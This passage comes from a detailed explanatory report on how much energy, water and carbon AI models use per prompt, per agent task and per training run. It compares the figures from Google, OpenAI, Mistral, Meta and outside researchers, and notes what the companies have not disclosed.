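The study leaves out training, data storage, internet traffic and the user's own phone or laptop. It covers only text prompts to the Gemini apps, not images, video or the AI answers in Google Search. It also describes a single month, May 2025. The researchers say the median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, or about 8 Wh, and a figure that changes so fast is a poor guide to December 2026. Other researchers now treat De Vries-Gao's 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request as far too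 high, but it was not an absurd guess for its time if Google's median was 8 Wh a year later.

### What the median hides

Google's energy figure for the "median prompt" is the average for one model. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model and ranked the models, rather than individual prompts, from lowest to highest. It then counted up through the models' prompts to the halfway one and published the average for the model that served it.

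Google's method can make the median fall sharply when electricity use barely changes. Suppose an app has a small model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and a large one that uses 2 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 49 to 51 per cent, the reported median falls by 90 per cent, from 2 Wh to 0.2 Wh. The mean falls only from 1.12 Wh to 1.08 Wh, and the app uses only 3 per cent less electricity.

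The paper gives no evidence that Google got its 33-fold reduction this way. The researchers attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. But they didn't publish the mean energy per prompt for either year, so nobody outside Google knows how much it fell.

They prefer the median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, either because they are very long or because they go to a model that few people use. Those prompts would raise the mean and make it unrepresentative. This is a good reason to use the median when estimating how much energy a typical user's prompt uses. But Guterres asked for the full impact of AI systems, which has to include the energy-intensive prompts.

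Ritchie (2025) pointed out in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* that Google also gave no distribution of prompt lengths, so it is hard to know what length of answer the 0.24 Wh figure represents. Couch (2026) wrote in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that publishing such numbers with so few details felt like a "deliberate attempt" to seem to answer the question while answering as little of it as possible. This is a fair description of what OpenAI did, but it's harsh on Google, which explained its method at length.

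### Altman's sentence about ChatGPT

OpenAI's figure comes from a blog post of 10 June 2025 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" and about 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman gave no method and didn't say which models or what length of query he meant, whether the average included images, or whether the energy figure included idle machines and cooling.

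Altman's water figure of 0.32 mL doesn't show what his estimates include. In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) assumed that OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's data centres, with 0.30 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for cooling and another 3.14 litres for generating the electricity. At those rates, 0.34 Wh would take about 0.09 mL for cooling alone or about 1.2 mL including electricity generation, and neither matches Altman's figure.

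Researchers have still adopted Altman's figure. Bahi gives his 0.34 Wh as the reference value for a short chat answer because it is the median of seven estimates. The other six at least suggest that it is about right.

### How outsiders estimate a prompt

Outside researchers can't read AI companies' meters, so they base their estimates on something they can observe. Much of the difference between their results comes from which measure they choose. Most count tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word.

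Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated that a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, would use about 0.3 Wh. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumed a size for the model, then worked out how many calculations the answer would need and how much energy the chips would use to do them. It considered the estimate relatively pessimistic.

Jegham and colleagues estimated the energy use of 30 models from published data on how quickly they answer. They multiplied the time by each request's assumed share of a server's power. For example, a server that can draw 10.2 kilowatts might handle eight requests at once. Because it doesn't run at full power, each request accounts for about 0.65 kilowatts. A two-second answer then uses about 0.4 Wh, including the building's overhead. They estimate that a short GPT-4o query uses 0.42 Wh.

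The method's great advantage is that it works on any commercial model, but it relies on a guess about how many requests a server handles at once. If the server handled sixteen at the same speed, the estimate would halve. The researchers also guessed which chips some models run on. They concluded that GPT-4o mini uses as much energy as the larger GPT-4o because they thought OpenAI was running the smaller model on older hardware.

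*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka et al., 2025) simulated 10,000 queries on heavily used servers running large open models, which anyone can download and test. The median query used 0.31 Wh, and half used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The researchers all work for Microsoft, but the study uses public data and open models, so it gives no information about Microsoft's own products.

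Two benchmarks measure the energy directly, again with open models. The AI Energy Score runs every model on the same type of chip, one request at a time. ML.ENERGY imitates a commercial service, where each chip handles many requests together. For Llama 3.1 70B, Oviedo and colleagues report an average of 1.72 Wh per query from the AI Energy Score and a median of 0.04 Wh from the latest version of ML.ENERGY.

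Most of that 43-fold gap probably comes from batching, or processing many requests together. A chip has to fetch the model from memory to produce each token, but one fetch can serve dozens of users. Testing one request at a time is reasonable for comparing models, but not for estimating what a popular chatbot uses. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that estimates made under such conditions are 4 to 20 times too high.

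| Estimate | Design | Short text answer | Long or reasoning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Calculation from the assumed size of GPT-4o | 0.3 Wh | 2.5 Wh with 10,000 tokens of input |
| Jegham and colleagues | Response times and assumed hardware, 30 models | 0.07 to 24 Wh, GPT-4o 0.42 Wh | 0.34 to 39 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Simulation of open models on busy servers | 0.31 Wh | 3.9 Wh |
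| AI Energy Score | Measured chip energy, one request at a time | 1.72 Wh (Llama 3.1 70B) | not compared here |
| ML.ENERGY | Measured chip energy, many requests at once | 0.04 Wh (Llama 3.1 70B) | 7.5 Wh (DeepSeek-R1, newer chips) |

Estimates for the default chatbots agree fairly well. The figures from Google and Altman and the three modelled estimates in the table range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8, as Bahi notes. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, because the modellers assumed answers of 300 to 500 tokens, while Google and OpenAI never said how long theirs were.

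A newer estimate is higher because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 Wh. Even at that rate, an average American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1 per cent.

### Why one water figure is sixteen times another

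In the UN University report behind the Initiative, Aczel and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.42 Wh each. At that rate, it would use 383 GWh of electricity and about 3.8 billion litres of water a year, which is 4.2 mL of water per prompt. Google's figure is 0.26 mL per prompt, about a sixteenth as much.

The energy estimates explain only a small part of the gap, since 0.42 Wh is 1.75 times 0.24 Wh. The remaining factor of nine comes from the water assigned to each kilowatt-hour. Google counted only the water used to cool its own data centres, about 1.1 litres, while Aczel and colleagues counted only the water used to generate the electricity, about 9.9 litres.

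The next table shows water used for cooling and for power generation side by side where possible. The second row keeps Google's figures for energy and cooling water, adds water for power generation at the US average rate that Jegham and colleagues used, and replaces market-based carbon with location-based carbon. The figures in the last three rows are calculated from the sources' totals and rates.

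| One short text prompt | Energy | Cooling water | Water for electricity | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's median, as published | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | not counted | 0.03 g |
| Google's median, wider boundary | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | 0.75 mL | 0.09 g |
| GPT-4o, Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 Wh | 0.11 mL | 1.3 mL | 0.15 g |
| ChatGPT, Aczel and colleagues | 0.42 Wh | not counted | 4.2 mL | 0.18 g |

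With the wider boundary, Google's prompt uses about 1 mL of water (a fifth of a teaspoon), four times the published figure. That is probably the best single estimate for a prompt answered in the United States.

The UN University figure of 4.2 mL looks too high for ChatGPT if most of its requests run in the United States. The calculation is sound, but Aczel and colleagues used the world's average electricity, which includes a lot of hydropower and the evaporation from its reservoirs. By their numbers, American electricity takes at least 43 per cent less water than the world average.

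Google's own comparison is also unfair. Elsworth and colleagues described 0.26 mL as orders of magnitude less than earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL. But the 45 mL comes from the French developer Mistral's lifecycle analysis, which covers much more than cooling. Some of the difference may reflect efficient data centres, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

### Reasoning, agents, images and video

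There is little public evidence for anything heavier than a chat answer. Bahi found that only Google, OpenAI and Mistral had published any per-query figures by October 2026, and Mistral's cover carbon and water but not energy. No company had published measurements for its leading video or agent systems, so the values below come from outside the companies.

| Task | Reference value | Range | Main evidence |
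|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16 to 0.99 Wh | 7 estimates, 2 of them from developers |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63 to 13 Wh | Measurements of open models |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5 to 6.0 Wh | Models of commercial services |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1 to 34 Wh | 9 of 10 estimates from one study |
| One short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3 to 944 Wh | Measurements of open models |
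| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60 to 290 Wh | One person's usage logs |

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the working is often many times longer than the answer. This added text accounts for almost all of the extra energy used. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured 21 to 75 per cent more tokens per problem with extended thinking, while the energy per token changed by less than 1 per cent. In the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, a typical reasoning query produced about 5,000 tokens, compared with 300 for an ordinary one, and used 13 times as much energy.

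The highest estimates for reasoning are about ten times higher again. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a long prompt to OpenAI's o3 uses 39 Wh, give or take 20. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a study of how to run agents on cleaner power, uses a figure of 33.8 Wh for a long GPT-5 prompt with high reasoning. Both figures depend on assumptions about hardware that only OpenAI could confirm.

Agents use more energy because one instruction sets off a chain of requests. For example, when someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the model generates a request for a file. The user's computer sends back the file along with the whole conversation so far, and the model processes all of it before taking the next step. This can happen dozens of times, and the conversation gets longer each time.

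The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, estimates that his prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used about 150 Wh each, or about 170 kWh in total. He typed 1,138 prompts over eight weeks in mid-2026. According to his logs, these set off more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96 per cent of the tokens were text the agent was rereading, and only 0.4 per cent were new text it wrote.

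The token counts are reliable because the software records them, but the energy per token is a guess. A model can store the results of reading a passage and reuse them, so rereading uses much less energy than reading for the first time, but no developer has said how much less. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for rereading, and Hausfather assumed that it also uses a tenth of the energy. His range of 60 to 290 Wh comes mostly from replacing that tenth with 1 per cent and 25 per cent.

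Couch had done a similar calculation in January 2026. His median Claude Code session used 41 Wh, against about 600 Wh for Hausfather's, mainly because Hausfather's sessions were larger. Couch's median session processed about 590,000 tokens and Hausfather's around ten million, so both come to between 60 and 70 Wh per million tokens. This is only weak confirmation because both men took their energy assumptions from other people's estimates and from Anthropic's prices.

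One outside estimate allows a rough check of Couch's figures. His typical working day used about 1,300 Wh and cost about $17.50. If Anthropic had used the same energy per dollar across all its revenue, then about $10 billion a year, it would have needed about 85 megawatts to run its models. Josh You of Epoch AI had separately estimated more than 80 megawatts. Because the two results are close, Couch's estimate is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

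Both men use AI far more than most people. Hausfather's average day with Claude Code uses about 3 kWh, roughly a tenth of an American household's daily electricity. Couch's typical day uses less than a twentieth.

Batching may also help agents less than it helps chatbots. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports tests in which an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per token written as a fully loaded server. The chips used part of that energy while waiting for the agent's tools to finish. A commercial service could process other customers' requests during those waits, so 63 is closer to a worst case than an average.

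Aczel and colleagues estimate that a typical image uses 2.9 Wh, about seven times the 0.42 Wh they assume for a ChatGPT prompt. One of the UN University's comparisons gives a much larger ratio, 60 times a short text answer, because that answer comes from a small model and uses about 0.05 Wh.

Energy use varies more for video than for any other task. Aczel and colleagues report measurements from 0.14 Wh for a short, very low-resolution clip to more than 415 Wh for a long, sharp one. For common video models, energy rises with the square of the number of frames, so halving a clip's length cuts its energy by about three quarters. Halving both the width and the height cuts the number of pixels to a quarter and the energy to a sixteenth. A single average per video would therefore mean very little, and a developer's default settings for length and resolution could affect energy use more than the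 efficiency of its chips. This evidence all comes from open models at modest resolutions, and nobody outside the companies knows whether their commercial video systems use more or less.

### From one prompt to a company's total

A company's total for running its models is a sum over all the kinds of work they do:

total energy = number of requests of each kind × mean energy for that kind, added up over all kinds

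Google has published a median for one kind of request, but not how many requests it receives. OpenAI has published a figure that may be a mean and covers an unknown mix of requests.

A service that receives 1,000 short chats at 0.34 Wh each uses 340 Wh. A second service that receives 900 short chats, 90 reasoning requests and 10 agent tasks uses about 2,230 Wh at the reference values in the last table, more than six times as much. The ten agent tasks account for two thirds of that total. Both services could truthfully publish a median of 0.34 Wh per request, but at 2.5 billion requests a day the first would use 310 GWh a year and the second about 2,000 GWh.

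The simulation by Oviedo and colleagues includes no agents, but multiplying its median by the number of queries also understates the total. The median query uses 0.31 Wh, which suggests 0.31 GWh a day for a billion daily queries, but they calculate 0.73 GWh, about 2.4 times as much. Idle machines, networking and uneven demand, which they add only when calculating totals, account for a factor of about 1.3. The remaining factor of about 1.8 arises because long answers pull the mean well above the median. When they make 10 per cent of the queries long reasoning ones, the total rises to 1.7 GWh a day.

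They expect better models, software and chips to bring that back down to about 0.8 GWh, which is plausible given what Google reported for a single year. But they also warn that more efficient queries can lead people to use more of them, and the spread of agents suggests this is already happening. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each sent twenty chats and ten agent tasks a day, this would draw about 63 gigawatts, roughly the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026. The chats would account for less than 0.3 gigawatts of that.

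The UN University's estimate of 383 GWh for ChatGPT treats every request as a short text prompt. That is about an eighth of the electricity Microsoft's data centres in Boydton used in a year, and 0.4 per cent of the 93 TWh that Aczel and colleagues attribute to AI worldwide in 2025. Either the world's most popular chatbot accounts for a tiny part of AI's electricity use, or the estimate leaves out most of what the chatbot does. Training, images, agents and other companies' systems must explain much of the difference, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

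A developer could settle this by publishing the number of requests and the mean energy for each kind of task. If it considered the number of requests a trade secret, it could publish only the total energy, which would still be more useful than any median. Google must have known the total energy and the number of prompts for the Gemini apps in May 2025, because its researchers divided one by the other to calculate each model's average.

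## What do lifecycle analyses and training figures show?

By January 2025, Mistral Large 2, a language model from the French developer Mistral AI, had a footprint of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e and 281 million litres of water. These totals come from a lifecycle analysis, which adds up a product's impacts from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. They include training the model, making servers and answering users' prompts. Mistral didn't publish the electricity use behind the totals, so outsiders can't check the carbon figure.

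Training figures for some open models are easier to check. Researchers published enough data on Lucie 7B, a small French model, for anyone to recalculate its training footprint of 21.1 tonnes.

### How a lifecycle analysis works

The international standards ISO 14040 and ISO 14044 divide a lifecycle analysis into four stages. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply the standards to AI models.

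The analyst first chooses a functional unit, the thing whose impact the study measures, such as one trained model or one batch of answers. At this stage the analyst also sets the study's boundary, for example by deciding whether the building counts. The analyst then compiles an inventory of the electricity, water and materials going in and the gases and waste coming out. Third, the analyst converts the inventory into impacts. A kilogram of the refrigerant R134a, for instance, counts as 1,430 kilograms of CO₂. Finally, the analyst works out which parts of the total matter most and how reliable the data are.

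Because a server may run hundreds of jobs, analysts usually spread its manufacturing emissions over its expected life and assign each job a share according to the hours it takes. Suppose making a server emits 3,000 kg of CO₂e. If the server lasts six years, a 90-day training run takes up about 4 per cent of its life and accounts for 123 kg. If the owner replaces it after four years, the same run accounts for 185 kg.

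In simplified form, Fernandez and colleagues calculate the footprint of one answer like this:

footprint per answer = running the model + share of hardware manufacture + (experiments + training) ÷ all the answers the model ever gives

Nobody knows how many answers a model will give in total until the developer retires it. If experiments and training emit 1,000 tonnes, they add 1 gram to each answer if the model gives a billion answers, but 0.01 grams if it gives 100 billion.

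### Mistral's totals

The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out Mistral's analysis with support from ADEME, the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) calls the study the first comprehensive lifecycle analysis of an AI model. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) points out that Sasha Luccioni and colleagues had already published a partial analysis of the open model BLOOM. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* makes the narrower claim that no major generative AI company had released comparable audited results before.

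The shares in the table come from *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials*, an article that summarises Mistral's infographic.

| | Carbon | Water | Mineral depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total to January 2025 | 20,400 tonnes CO₂e | 281 million litres | 660 kg antimony equivalent |
| Share from training and inference | 85.5% | 91% | 29% |
| Share from making, transporting and retiring servers | 11% | 5% | 61% |
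| One 400-token answer | 1.14 g | 45 mL | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent |

Antimony equivalent weights each material by its known reserves and extraction rate. A kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kg of antimony equivalent, so Mistral's total equals the depletion from extracting about 280 kg of gold. Most of this depletion comes from the servers, which account for only a small part of the carbon and water. A developer that reported only carbon and water would give readers little idea of its demand for minerals.

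Mistral calls the total the footprint of training, but also says that it covers 18 months of use. Orland (2025), in *Mistral’s new “environmental audit” shows how much AI is hurting the planet*, reads it as training and use together, which is the more sensible reading. But Mistral released the model in July 2024, only six months before the cut-off date, so the 18 months probably include development.

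Luccioni, who leads climate work at the AI company Hugging Face, told Orland that the study was "a great first step" but lacked important details of the method and the total energy use. The missing energy figure is a serious omission because it can't be calculated from emissions alone. Training and inference account for about 17,400 tonnes of the emissions. If all of that came from electricity, Mistral would have used about 44 GWh if its grids emitted 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 87 GWh if they emitted 200 grams.

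Mistral also didn't separate training from inference, although it proposes requiring developers to publish the impact of training. Its other figures can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on inference's share. At 0.16 mg each, about 4.1 billion answers would account for all 660 kg of mineral depletion, leaving none for training. Those answers would have emitted about 4,700 tonnes of CO₂e, or 23 per cent of the carbon total. If the figures for one answer are typical of actual use, training must have caused most of the emissions.

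On the same assumption, the whole footprint came to at least 5 grams per answer by January 2025, more than four times the 1.14 grams that Mistral publicised. The average would have fallen as people kept using the model. Aczel and colleagues estimate that inference takes 80 to 90 per cent of AI's energy across the whole industry, but the share can be very different for a new model with few users.

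### Why 1.14 grams and 0.03 grams don't compare

Mistral's figure for one answer is 38 times Google's 0.03 grams for a median Gemini prompt, partly because Mistral used location-based emissions for its electricity and Google used market-based ones. Google's figure would be about 0.09 grams by Mistral's method, which would make Mistral's about 13 times as large.

Several other differences could explain the rest. Mistral's figure is for a 400-token answer from a single model with 123 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Google's is for an answer of unknown length from whichever model served its median prompt. Mistral found that impacts are roughly proportional to model size, so a smaller Google model could account for much of the gap. Google's figure is also a few months newer, and the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year.

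Both figures include some hardware manufacturing, so manufacturing is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Mistral gave no energy figure for its answer, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the power stations.

### Google's measure of carbon per calculation

*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu et al., 2025) covers five generations of Google's AI chips, known as tensor processing units (TPUs). It estimates emissions for one AI computer, meaning the chips and the ordinary server that controls them, from raw materials to disposal, with an assumed life of six years. The estimate includes a share of the building and its cooling but excludes racks, network equipment and separate storage.

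Manufacture, transport, construction and disposal emit 692 kg of CO₂e for each of Google's v6e chips, launched in 2024. Six years of electricity adds 5,759 kg by the location-based method, 2,141 kg by the market-based method, or 3,305 kg if Google counts only clean power available on the same grid in the same hour. The 692 kg is therefore 11 to 24 per cent of the total, depending on the method.

The researchers' own measure, compute carbon intensity, divides the lifetime emissions by the number of calculations the chips perform:

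compute carbon intensity = grams of CO₂e ÷ billions of billions of calculations

The v6e emits 156 grams per billion billion calculations by the market-based method, about a third of the 460 grams for the v4i, launched four years earlier. Multiplying a chip's figure by the number of calculations in a training run gives an estimate of the run's emissions. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 314,000 billion billion calculations. On Google's v5p chip, at 283 grams per billion billion, that would emit 89 tonnes, or about 208 tonnes if emissions from electricity were counted by the location-based method.

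These are fleet-wide averages, which may not fit a particular job. The fleet-wide measure fell by 61 per cent from the v5e to the newer v6e. When Schneider and colleagues ran two training jobs on both chips, emissions on the v6e were 39 per cent lower for one job and 27 per cent lower for the other.

Compute carbon intensity is also a ratio, so it can improve while emissions rise. A v6e has about 80 per cent more lifetime emissions than a v5e because it is larger, has much more memory and uses more power. Google's total emissions depend on how many chips it runs, which the study doesn't give.

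### Nvidia's footprint stops at the factory gate

Nvidia supplies most other AI developers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run their models. Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives the emissions from making one board of eight H100 GPUs as 1,312 kg of CO₂e, or 164 kg per GPU. Nvidia puts the equivalent figure for the newer B200 at 2,274 kg, or 284 kg per GPU. Memory accounts for almost half of the B200 figure. The consultancy WSP did both studies, and a third party reviewed them.

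The boundary is "cradle to gate", meaning from raw materials until the board leaves the factory. It excludes the electricity the board will use, its disposal and the rest of the server. For a server with four H100s in the French supercomputer that trained Lucie 7B, making everything except the GPUs emitted 1,400 kg, about twice as much as making the GPUs, so a study that counted only Nvidia's board would miss most of the manufacturing emissions.

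Nvidia describes the B200 as an improvement because manufacturing emissions per unit of computation fell by 24 per cent, from 0.66 to 0.50 grams per billion billion calculations. Google's figure for the v6e is 38 grams, 76 times as high, but the two can't be compared directly because the companies used different methods. Nvidia's figures are consistent with boards running nonstop at their listed peak speed for about four years. Google counted the calculations its chips performed, which for the v6e works out at about a tenth of what its peak speed would allow. Google also included the host server and the building.

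Greenpeace calculated that renewables supplied only 24 per cent of the electricity used by the top 20 manufacturing suppliers in East Asia. Greenpeace is campaigning for Nvidia to invest in renewable power there, but it based the percentage on the suppliers' own answers to a disclosure questionnaire.

### Microsoft's comparison of cooling methods

*Using Life Cycle Assessment to Drive Innovation for Sustainable Cool Clouds*, by Alissa, Nick and colleagues, compares four ways to cool Microsoft's servers. Air cooling is the baseline. The others are cold plates, which carry liquid across the top of each chip, and two kinds of immersion, in which whole servers sit in tanks of fluid. The analysis covers chips, servers, buildings and the grid, from raw materials to disposal.

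The liquid cooling methods reduced lifetime emissions by 15 to 21 per cent, energy demand by 15 to 20 per cent and water consumption by 31 to 52 per cent compared with air cooling. The water figure includes water used at power stations and factories, so the methods don't just shift water use from the site to the grid.

The electricity supply affected emissions more than the cooling method did. Microsoft reported that switching from an ordinary grid to renewable power cut emissions by 85 to 90 per cent with any of the four cooling methods. Manufacturing, construction and disposal therefore account for at most 10 to 15 per cent of emissions on an ordinary grid, which is close to Google's location-based result.

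The study covered ordinary processors, and Microsoft planned a follow-up on AI chips. Some suppliers refused to share their data, so the researchers estimated the missing figures. The published savings can help an engineer choose a cooling system, but they don't show the footprint of any particular data centre.

### Mines, buildings, waste and land

The next table shows which parts of a footprint each analysis includes.

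| Study | Raw materials | Buildings | Disposal | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | carbon, water and minerals | yes | yes | no |
| Google's TPUs | carbon only | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia's boards | carbon only | no | no | no |
| Microsoft's cooling | carbon, energy and water | yes | yes | not among the main results |
| Lucie 7B | carbon only | no | yes | no |

None of these studies gives a figure for land, though Guterres asked for one. A study that includes raw materials may still leave out effects of mining. Carbon figures include emissions from the fuel that miners burn, and Mistral's antimony equivalents measure scarcity, but neither measures river pollution or deforestation. Researchers have begun to study effects on wildlife. *BIRDS* (2026) examines the biodiversity impact of running language models.

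These studies usually count disposal as a small amount of carbon, which doesn't show how much electronic waste AI hardware creates or where it ends up. NVIDIA's report for the year to January 2026 describes recycling programmes and help for customers who want to resell old servers, but its section on end-of-life management gives no tonnages. A rough figure would be easy to calculate, since a board of eight B200s weighs 32 kg. A cloud provider that retired a million of these GPUs would have 4,000 tonnes of boards to resell or recycle, plus the rest of the servers.

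Using chips for longer spreads their manufacturing emissions over more work and delays the waste. The owners of the French supercomputer expect to use its chips intensively for five or six years, then for lighter work for several more. Companies that want the newest hardware may replace their chips much sooner.

Google's more recent account of AI's impact, *AI’s Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), is narrower than its TPU study. Its assessment of AI's environmental footprint covers only data centres' electricity and water use.

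### From GPU-hours to tonnes

Developers often measure a training run in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Developers trained Lucie 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, over about three months on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. Léobet and colleagues published every number needed to convert the model's GPU-hours into tonnes of CO₂e.

| Step | Calculation | Result | Main assumption |
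|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | taken from the study | 574,564 GPU-hours | Failed runs and earlier experiments don't count |
| Electricity per GPU-hour | 10,299 MWh ÷ 11.39 million GPU-hours | 0.904 kWh | The run used as much power per hour as the machine's average job |
| Electricity for the run | 574,564 × 0.904 kWh | 520 MWh | Cooling and storage count in proportion |
| Emissions from electricity | 520 MWh × 21.7 g per kWh | 11.3 tonnes | France's average grid mix in 2024 |
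| Emissions from hardware | 574,564 × 17.05 g | 9.8 tonnes | Servers last ten years, and the building doesn't count |
| Total | 11.3 + 9.8 | 21.1 tonnes | |

The hardware line also includes small amounts for leaking refrigerant and diesel for backup generators.

The electricity grid affects the total most. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, so making the hardware accounts for almost half of the total. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the total for the same run would be about 218 tonnes, and hardware would account for less than 5 per cent. Cutting the servers' life from ten years to six, as in Google's study, raises the total only from 21.1 to 23.6 tonnes.

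An outsider without meter readings could estimate the electricity use fairly closely. An H100 typically uses 700 watts, so 574,564 GPU-hours would use 402 MWh. Multiplying by the centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.21 gives 487 MWh, 6 per cent below the figure in the table. The estimate is less accurate if the chips are often idle or the rest of the server uses an unusually large amount of power.

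Léobet and colleagues overestimate the cooling water used by the training run. They attribute 76,000 litres to it, which is 5 per cent of what the whole computing centre consumed. But the run took 5 per cent of the computing time only on the centre's H100 section, which used less than half of the centre's electricity. At the centre's average of about 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour, the run consumed about 36,000 litres. The researchers' total also leaves out the water used to generate the run's electricity, which was roughly another 450,000 litres at the French rate they quote.

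These mistakes and omissions are easy to find because the researchers published their inputs. They also list most of the weaknesses themselves. The study had no formal outside review of the kind ISO standards describe, so Mistral's is stronger in that respect. The French study is much more useful to an outsider who wants to check the numbers.

### Training figures for open and closed models

Some developers publish GPU-hours or emissions in a model card, a document that describes a model and how they built it. Meta has done so for Llama, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It reported about 31 tonnes of CO₂e for training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. This figure covers only electricity and is still higher than Lucie 7B's total, but Meta used an American grid, older chips and a different amount of training data.

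The model card for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, lists 39.3 million GPU-hours on H100s for three model sizes. Meta estimated emissions of 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based one. At 700 watts per GPU, the training used about 27.5 GWh, so the location-based figure implies roughly 410 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible. The market-based figure alone gives no indication of the size of the run.

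Other open-weight developers vary in what they disclose. Fernandez and colleagues list OLMo 2, from the American research institute Ai2, and Llama 3 as models whose developers have reported energy requirements and emissions. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train and estimated the cost of renting the chips. Readers can convert the hours to electricity use, but to estimate emissions they have to guess where the power came from.

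Closed models are available only through the developer's service or its partners. In 2021, researchers at Google published training figures for OpenAI's GPT-3 and four of Google's own models. Google's 2025 study of Gemini prompts excluded training.

Even a careful figure for one training run covers only part of the work of developing a model. Developers run many experiments first, and they may use other models to write training data or grade answers. After the main run, they train the model further for particular skills, and some keep retraining it while it is in service. The 27.5 GWh for training Llama 3.1 equals about 0.15 per cent of Meta's electricity use in 2024. Most of the rest went to other uses, including ordinary computing for Facebook and Instagram, but the model card doesn't show how much went to experiments or to running Llama.

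## What have OpenAI, Anthropic and other model developers published?

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published no emissions figures, sustainability reports or net-zero pledges, according to *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). Both have promised to limit their data centres' effects on neighbours' electricity bills and water, but without giving totals for electricity or water use. They rent much of their computing, so much of their footprint is included in the totals of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other suppliers but not shown separately.

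### The record for each developer

In the table, "not published" means that Raimonde and Maxwell reported in August 2026 that the company had released nothing of the kind. "Not found" means only that searches up to 5 December 2026 turned up nothing, though a document may exist. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX.

| Developer | Emissions inventory | Sustainability report | Electricity and water totals | Renewable power by 2030 |
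|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | not published by August, not found since | not published by August, not found since | not found | no commitment found |
| Anthropic | not published by August, not found since | not published by August, not found since | not found | no commitment found |
| SpaceXAI | not found | not found | not found | no commitment found |

OpenAI's one well-known environmental disclosure is Altman's two figures for an average ChatGPT query, which can't be used to calculate a company total. Mistral, a much smaller company, has published more. Its lifecycle analysis gives carbon and water totals for one model. Google has published figures for a median Gemini prompt, and Meta has published training figures for its Llama models, but neither company has published a total for all its AI.

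The table omits the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but that doesn't mean they publish nothing. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, which would use about 2.5 GWh at the rate of electricity use measured for Lucie 7B. This rough estimate covers only that training run, not the whole company.

California's SB 253 offered the best chance of a first emissions report from OpenAI or Anthropic. The law required large companies to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in November 2026. It applies to about 2,500 firms, including the big AI companies, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). Marketplace noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had issued a carbon report before, but didn't establish what either had filed. Neither company's filing had been found by 5 December, though they may have filed on time and the documents may be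 hard to find.

Both companies were preparing to count their emissions, whatever they decide to publish. Anthropic was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting firm, and had advertised for a director of infrastructure and energy accounting. OpenAI was looking for a head of environmental, social and governance reporting, and told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was coordinating with its data centre partners before the deadline.

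On 2 December 2026, the legal group ClientEarth and the Dutch advocacy group Leitmotiv filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Special Procedures of the UN Human Rights Council, a system of independent experts. According to Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026), the groups fault OpenAI for not publicly documenting its emissions or its plans to reduce them. OpenAI replied that it works with partners that prioritise clean energy. That may be true, but such partners can still burn a lot of gas, and the reply included no figures.

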